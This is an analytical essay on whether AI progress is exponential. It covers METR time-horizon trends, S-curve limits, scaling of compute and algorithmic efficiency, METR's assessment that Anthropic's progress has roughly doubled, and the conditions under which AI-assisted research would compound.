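The second model also caps the horizon at four times its level of 6 June 2026, because each of the model's two parts can at most double after its inflection point. Up to early July, the model's projections are close to METR's older trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. Extending that trend from GPT-5's level gives about six hours in June, so the cap is at most 25 hours on the original tasks, or nearly 40 after the same adjustment as before. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is already at that limit. The evidence against this model is weaker than the evidence against the simple S-curve, because Astra's result comes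 from a third set of tasks that may need a further adjustment.

Ge and colleagues prove a more general result about products of S-curves. If three technologies multiply one another's effects, and each grows at the same rate until its own inflection point, total growth starts at three times that rate, falls to twice the rate after the first inflection, falls to the rate itself after the second, and stops after the third. Without new technologies, growth should therefore slow in steps long before it ends. METR's doubling times have shortened since 2024, so if this model is right, new technologies must have been joining the product. Ge and colleagues accept that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would keep the exponential going, and say we can't tell from the data whether to expect one.

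### Why early data can't settle the matter

An S-curve is hard to recognise before it bends. If it starts out level with an exponential, then by the time it reaches 10 per cent of its ceiling it is 10 per cent below the exponential, and the same match holds at other percentages. The table shows the resulting time lag, assuming the horizon initially doubles every four months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall against the exponential | Delay |
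|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | about 2 days |
| 10% | 10% | under 3 weeks |
| 50% (inflection point) | 50% | 4 months |
| 90% | 90% | 13 months |

Even at the S-curve's inflection point, the exponential is only twice as high. The interval for Mythos Preview spans a factor of more than six, so one measurement that close to the upper limit of the test could not distinguish the two curves. Several accurate measurements in a row could, because the S-curve's growth rate would have fallen by half by the inflection point. Forecasters would still get little warning, since the S-curve takes only about a year to rise from half its ceiling to nine-tenths of it.

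METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-curve to its own data. It has seen no slowdown, and when the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, tiny changes in them produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to trust any particular estimate, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling, since the early data would look the same if growth slowed later. An exponential fitted METR's data up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date.

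### Longer runs or better models?

Critics suspect that horizons have grown because developers let models run for longer. METR's method doesn't rule this out. METR picks a harness to suit each model and checks that the model had enough tokens to do its best, so a newer model may use far more computation than an older one did. The horizon is therefore closer to the best performance METR can get from a model than to its performance with a fixed amount of computation.

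Extra time helps a model only if it can use that time well, which on long tasks depends on how reliable it is at each step. Halving the chance of a fatal mistake at each step doubles the number of steps a model has an even chance of finishing. That number is 69 when the chance of a fatal mistake is 1 per cent, 138 when it is half a per cent, and nearly 700 when it is a tenth of a per cent.

This would make horizons grow exponentially if error rates fell by a constant proportion each year. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and others that similarly concludes that shrinking improvements in single steps can compound into exponential growth in task length. It also fits METR's report that early agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills for each step.

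The two explanations are hard to separate, because one way to make fewer mistakes is to spend more tokens on checking. The best available evidence comes from tests that limit resources. On WeirdML V2, scores kept rising but showed no acceleration in 2024. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra beat its predecessor in about half the time. Longer runs are therefore unlikely to explain all the growth in horizons, but they may well explain part of the acceleration since 2024.

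A direct test would run Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a 2026 model on METR's tasks with the same harness and token limit, then repeat this at several larger limits. If the old model's horizon stayed near an hour at every limit while the new model's kept growing, the difference would come from the models. If the gap nearly disappeared at equal limits, most of the trend would come from using more tokens per task.

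### Horizons on real work

Ramez Naam uses the AI companies' own records to argue that METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work. In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI published how often its agents completed the company's own research tasks, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person.

Naam pointed out that on tasks of under 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without human help only 86 per cent of the time. He put their 80 per cent horizon at about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average for that period. By contrast, ECI scores converted into horizons implied about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress from AI Futures Project, had also put the 80 per cent horizon at about 11 hours by July 2026.

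Naam updated the comparison in November, after OpenAI had published more data and Google had released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he put the 80 per cent horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons implied by benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The 16-minute figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that were unclear or impossible and for tools that failed. Google's chart covers a single period, so it offers no evidence about growth.

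Part of this gap is expected, because OpenAI's estimates presumably reflect researchers who know the work, while METR's contractors are new to it. Naam accepts that this difference alone could account for a factor of up to ten. He also uses converted ECI scores for the newest models, which exaggerates how much METR has measured. His September article gives METR's measured 80 per cent horizon for Mythos Preview as about three hours, which is 11 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. But OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October, so the true gap is probably larger.

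His claim about slow growth depends heavily on the choice of 80 per cent. OpenAI reported that between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula can convert these rates into rough horizons if we assume the typical task in each group is near the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

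| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80 per cent horizon hardly grew, as Naam found, while the 50 per cent horizon grew almost as fast as METR's. These are rough estimates, since each curve rests on two points and the 80 per cent horizon lies far below both, but they agree with Naam's figures for short tasks. The same records can support opposite conclusions because the agents got much better at long tasks but still failed at a persistent share of short ones. Unclear instructions and broken tools could cause such failures however capable the model was, though Naam tried to allow for them.

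The relevant time horizon depends on the work. Someone who can check a result quickly and try again will benefit from a model that succeeds half the time. A research programme that runs for weeks without supervision needs far more than 80 per cent reliability at each stage.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers had changed which tasks they delegated to the agents, which could explain part of the rise in the company's figures. The figures exaggerate the improvement if researchers learned to hand over the tasks that suit agents best, but understate it if they handed over harder tasks of the same length as the models got better.

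Researchers also used far more computation. According to Infobae, the average researcher's agents worked 11 times as many total hours in October as in May. Much of this increase came from running several agents at once, so it's unclear how much more computation each task received. Still, the increase means that OpenAI's records, like METR's, don't show what happens when computation is held fixed.

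Success rates also depend on the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore move the overall success rate considerably even if no model improved. METR found that time horizons grew exponentially in several fields, though their lengths differed widely, and expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

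In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the writer Richard Hanania used Naam's chart to answer a critic who had extrapolated METR's trend and the ECI to argue that very powerful AI was close. The chart supports Hanania on the current level, since 16 minutes is far short of a working week. It is a weaker answer on growth, because a 30-fold gap represents about two years of progress if horizons on real work also double every five months.

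Epoch AI has since run a simpler test, using real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave the tasks to six models, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. Two of the six had the highest ECI scores of any model. The test is good evidence that high benchmark scores overstate how well models do ordinary office research. Measuring how fast the gap is closing would take repeated tests with graded scores, because this one covers a single date and uses a single pass mark.

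## What sustains the growth: compute, efficiency and AI-assisted research

The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen by about the same number of points each year since late 2024, while developers have multiplied the resources they put in. Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI progress is linear because it depends on the logarithm of resources, which grow exponentially. He adds that neither his claim nor the talk of exponential progress he disagrees with is quantitative.

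He thinks returns diminish strongly, but progress never reaches a plateau and slows only as much as the growth of resources slows. Once investors can no longer multiply their spending every year, progress will continue at a lower speed because chips will still give more computing power per dollar. He expects that after some point between 2029 and 2032, an improvement that used to take two and a half years will take about eight, unless someone finds a new algorithm that is more than an incremental improvement or AI crosses some threshold of capability.

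Another commenter objected that AI progress is exponential in a natural sense, because its economic value grows exponentially. Nesov replied that the value of any new technology grows exponentially in the early years of adoption. He finds AI unusual because the product itself reliably improves when developers spend more on it, though each further improvement costs much more than the last.

### Nesov's view in numbers

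Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory uses 5 times as much compute each year, and better methods make each unit of compute go 3 times as far, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Suppose this produces 15 points a year on the ECI, close to the recent trend. If returns are logarithmic:

points per year = k × ln(growth in compute × growth in efficiency)

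Since ln 15 is about 2.7, k is about 5.5, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 13 points. The table shows what happens when the inputs grow more slowly.

| Compute, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 15 |
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 10 |
| 1.4× | 3× | 4.2× | 8 |
| none | 3× | 3× | 6 |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.5× | 5 |

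Slowing compute growth from 5 times to 2 times a year reduces progress by only a third. Nesov's threefold slowdown would also require efficiency gains to slow, as in the last row.

The same figures imply exponential growth in the length of tasks models can complete. Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five more points on the ECI roughly double a model's time horizon. At 15 points a year the horizon doubles every four months, at 10 points every six months and at 5 points once a year. Nesov treats time horizons as the exception among measures of progress. So he and someone who calls progress exponential can agree on what every model can do and still disagree about whether to call the progress exponential.

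### How far the assumptions hold

The calculation assumes that a tenfold increase in effective compute always adds the same number of points. OpenAI's models fit this assumption poorly. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and came out almost two years later. Over that time, threefold yearly gains in efficiency should have multiplied effective compute by another 8 or 9. The formula then predicts a rise of about 25 points, but the actual rise in Epoch AI's data was 12, about what the formula gives for the extra compute alone. By contrast, o1 scored 17 points above GPT-4, although its base model predicted text hardly any better.

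The figure of 13 points per tenfold increase is therefore an average over different kinds of improvement. Larger pretraining runs gave less than that in those years, while reinforcement learning gave far more for the compute it used. As reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, further gains from it should require more compute, and the average may fall.

The estimate of efficiency matters too. The next table keeps the baseline of fivefold compute growth a year and 15 points of total progress, and shows how much progress would remain if compute grew more slowly.

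| Efficiency gain per year | Points per year if compute doubles | Points per year if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 9 | 4.5 |
| 3× | 10 | 6 |
| 10× | 11.5 | 9 |
| 400× | 13 | 12 |

The prediction of about 10 points for a mild slowdown barely depends on the efficiency estimate. The effect of a complete halt in compute growth is much harder to predict, since a halt could remove anything from a fifth to more than two-thirds of the progress. Google's Gemma models gained about 11 points a year at almost constant size, compared with the 6 the formula gives, so efficiency may contribute more than a threefold gain would imply. But Google may have trained the later models on much more text, and they probably learned from larger models, so some of the gain probably depended on compute.

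The assumption most likely to fail is that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate if compute growth slowed. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which take up much of a laboratory's research compute. Some methods also help only in large models, so researchers need large training runs to discover their value. If slower compute growth also cut efficiency gains from threefold to twofold a year, effective compute would grow fourfold a year and progress would fall to about 8 points instead of 10.

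### How fast the inputs grow

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four to five times a year. More recent figures for whole companies are similar. OpenAI's stock of computing power grew about 4.4-fold in 2025, and Anthropic's compute costs quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. The compute used in single pretraining runs has grown less regularly. The increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 averaged little more than threefold a year, and GPT-5 then used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

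Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary far more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that efficiency in language-model pretraining improved about threefold a year, with a plausible range from just under twofold to about fivefold. Ho and colleagues' median was about tenfold, with estimates as high as four-hundredfold. "Efficiency" also covers several things, including better algorithms and better training text. Patel and Han credit the text with most of the progress in pretraining.

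Revenue pays for a growing part of this. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, estimates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. He explains that total revenue growth could accelerate like this even if no company's own growth rate rose. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. For example, if one company has 80 per cent of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has 20 per cent and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing at its current rate once it accounts for most of the revenue.

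Growth at these rates can't last long. If OpenAI's stock of chips kept growing 4.4-fold a year from the end of 2025, the company would have the equivalent of about 145 million H100s by the end of 2028. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly a kilowatt with its share of servers and cooling, so 145 million of them would need around 145 gigawatts. Power stations in the United States produce just under 500 gigawatts on average. Newer chips do more work per watt, but even if they needed only a third of the power for the same computation, OpenAI would need almost 50 gigawatts.

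Money sets a similar limit. Anthropic has committed roughly $103 billion a year to its five largest compute contracts. If that amount quadrupled every year, it would reach about $6.6 trillion after three years, roughly a fifth of American economic output. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build, so a shortage of either could slow growth even while investors were willing to pay. Under these limits, growth could continue at the recent pace for perhaps two or three more years, which roughly fits Nesov's dates.

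### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic describes a laboratory whose models were improving faster even though its training compute was not growing faster. METR's researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to the passages quoted by Zvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff surveys, and records of how much code people wrote and how much they spent on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

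The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. That wider range is METR's judgement about capability, while the confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the index.

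Unreleased models account for part of the result. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7, published with its model Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer, unreleased models. The public models therefore already showed most of the acceleration on this index, and the unreleased ones increased it.

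The AECI may not capture what makes these models useful for research. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. Zvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not try to give it a full range of general skills.

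METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which makes the acceleration hard to reconcile with simple logarithmic returns. METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on scaling up compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. Under the earlier formula, progress at 1.9 times the old pace requires effective compute to grow about 170-fold a year instead of 15-fold. If training compute still grows fivefold, efficiency has to improve about 34-fold instead of threefold.

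Efficiency may really have improved that much. Alternatively, Anthropic may have found a kind of training that gives more points for the same effective compute, as OpenAI did with o1. Or the index may exaggerate the gains, because its benchmarks consist of the checkable tasks that developers train for. METR saw data on Anthropic's algorithmic progress that would help decide between these explanations, but Anthropic redacted them.

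### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it calls this very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If Anthropic is now improving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.6.

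AI mostly assists researchers rather than working independently. According to Naam, Anthropic's chart of its own research shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of tasks but completing none autonomously.

Anthropic's employees believe AI helps them much more than METR's figure suggests. In informal polls on Slack in October, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what employees had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. In May, METR (2026) also found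 that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it had a small sample and poorly framed questions.

The amount of code that employees write is easier to check. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that research output depends equally on code and on everything else:

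research output = code^½ × other work^½

If code increases eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa shows that the increase stays close to 2.8 times even if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes. If they are poor substitutes, researchers must have sped up enormously at coding and moved their time to other work; if they are good substitutes, researchers must be spending most of their time on code, with a smaller speed-up per hour.

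A researcher who gets 2.8 times as much done doesn't speed up the laboratory by 2.8 times, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

overall pace = labour speed^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same amount of compute, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. They would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

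Kwa's largest worry is that AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for the central estimate of 1.8 reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold, with researchers 2.1 times as productive and the overall pace only 1.5 times as fast. Some of the extra code is also barely useful, since people use AI to build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, and some goes into products rather than research.

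The range of 1.5 to 1.8 includes the factor of 1.6 implied by METR's guess. This mildly supports METR's conclusion, because Kwa used neither the index nor the redacted data. But the half-and-half split of researchers' time and the exponents in Greenblatt's formula are guesses. Anthropic wrote in April, when it released Mythos Preview, that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two.

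### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the ECI's rough doubling of pace in 2024 by company and finds that it happened mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, since they weren't good enough in 2024. So nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic's acceleration could also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, only later, rather than from coding agents.

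Nostalgebraist points out that the frontier sped up once, not twice as it would have if AI assistance had added a second doubling. Anthropic overtook OpenAI and became the frontier, much as its revenue is coming to dominate the industry's total. An article from a small news site, Bot Mutiny, fits this account. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found an acceleration factor of only 1.4 when it included every developer's models, and between 1.1 and 2.9 for Anthropic under other choices of analysis. METR suggests that the all-developer figure was 1.4 either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

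METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle the matter. A company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster, and its models will improve faster if reinforcement learning gives better returns. The finding also leaves out the compute used for experiments. Anthropic's spending on research compute grew roughly fivefold in the year to mid-2026, because its total compute costs quadrupled and research took a growing share of them. This fits the finding by the economists Imas and Garicano that faster-growing inputs appear to explain much of the industry's recent acceleration.

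However, Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so anyone who attributes the acceleration to the late arrival of reinforcement learning has to explain why scores did not speed up until October. METR also saw figures for training compute in each field, so its researchers should have noticed a large shift towards reinforcement learning. They allow for other causes in late 2025, when the pace changed, and credit AI with most of the acceleration only as of October 2026. Nostalgebraist may therefore be right about what started the acceleration, even if METR is right about what drives it now.

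Some of the recent growth may also have come from a single increase in model size. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) presents several versions of METR's chart redrawn by an AI model. On the original chart, Anthropic's scores rise by about 29 points a year after October 2025, but a sudden jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fits them almost as well. Anthropic's first Mythos model was a step up in size, so a jump there would be a gain from scale that may not recur every year. METR's data count against a jump with no change in slope afterwards.

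The newest models had little time to contribute to the 2026 gains. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 within about three months, so Model 2 can have helped with Model 3 for only a few weeks. If AI assistance did drive those gains, most of it must have come from older models such as Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, and the effects of the newest models are still to come.

### How much outsiders can check

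Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages. METR warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers disagreed about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Bot Mutiny adds that METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, and that it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. That check would have been useful here because a shift of compute towards capabilities would also explain faster progress.

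The uncensored part of the report also has limits. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program or another model can grade, and not to messier work. Anthropic's early models may also have scored too low. If the true earlier rate was 20 points a year instead of about 15, the recent rate of 29 would be 1.45 times as fast instead of 1.9 times. The estimated acceleration could also be too low, since METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and evidence that the index had sometimes understated improvements in real use.

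Anthropic broadly accepted the findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress within weeks. Jared Kaplan then published Anthropic's loss curve and some of its index scores in an article on 4 December. Outsiders can use these to follow the results of the research, but not to determine what caused them.

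Anthropic's agreement is weak confirmation. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and a claim that its research is speeding up appeals to investors. Its executives were also asking the whole industry to slow down, which is easier to justify if progress is accelerating.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes the steep fall in the company's log-perplexity in 2026 mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and less to automation. This doesn't contradict METR's account, which concerns benchmark scores at a different company, while Pachocki was writing about pretraining. But OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on AI agents. If such help were enough to double the pace of a laboratory's progress, OpenAI should have seen a second acceleration of its own. Its loss curve did steepen, but Pachocki credits mainly other causes, and GPT-6 Astra scored within the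 range that Epoch AI expected from the existing ECI trend.

### What would make the growth self-sustaining

AI can sustain its own growth by speeding up research only if each improvement in AI makes the next one come at least as quickly, even though improvements become harder to find. A one-time speedup is not enough, because a laboratory that doubled the speed of all its researchers would progress faster and then continue at the new speed.

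Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever the software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, the extra researchers exactly offset the extra work, and every doubling takes the same time.

| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Result |
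|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.75 times | progress speeds up |
| 2 times | the same | progress stays steady |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | progress slows down |

In the first row, if one doubling takes six months, the next takes four and a half, and the one after that about three and a half. The total stays under 24 months however many doublings follow. Unlimited doublings in two years are physically impossible, so some other limit would have to stop the process first. In the middle row the loop sustains itself, but under logarithmic returns the ECI would still rise in a straight line. Even AI that improved itself without human help could produce steady growth on the index.

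The shortage of chips for experiments makes the condition stricter. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling research labour without adding compute multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Progress would then speed up only if each doubling took less than 1.46 times as much work as the last. The real limit is usually lower, because his formula is about researchers who work twice as fast, and twice as many researchers usually achieve less than that. A laboratory whose chip supply is still growing can meet the condition more easily, but outside investment is then sustaining part of the growth.

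Naam estimates that the present loop, in which better AI speeds up AI progress, would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If each unit of progress in a self-sustaining loop leads to one more unit, the present loop would yield only 0.1 to 0.2 of a unit. Over all later rounds, the total would come to only 1.1 to 1.25 times the original improvement. Naam expects AI to become able to improve itself autonomously eventually, but doubts that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

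His estimate and METR's can both be right because they concern different things. METR estimated how much AI contributes to research now, after years of improvement. The strength of the loop depends on how much that contribution grows with each further improvement, compared with how much harder the next improvement is to find. AI could contribute a lot today and the loop could still be weak if better models add little more help, perhaps because people still have to choose the experiments and chips are scarce.

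The gap in judgement is one reason to expect a weak feedback loop for now. According to OpenAI's records, agents still fail at many research tasks that would take a person less than a day, and METR's staff found none of the tests that models had designed for them useful. If a laboratory automates everything except the choice of experiments, its progress will soon be limited by how quickly people can choose them. But Anthropic's staff told METR's researchers that fully autonomous contributions might soon play a larger role, and the researchers saw no strong evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would hold back progress over the next 12 months. They were not confident of this, because their understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

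Anthropic's progress over the next year will help to distinguish between these views. If AI is multiplying the pace by 1.6, another 29 points of progress might multiply it by 1.6 again. If improvements got no harder to find, those 29 points would take seven and a half months instead of twelve, and the next 29 would take less than five. If improvements got 1.6 times harder to find, the pace would stay at 29 points a year. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year requires something like the first case, while nostalgebraist's explanation implies the second. A rise well above 29 points by October 2027, with compute growing no faster than before, would be good evidence that AI's help with research is compounding.
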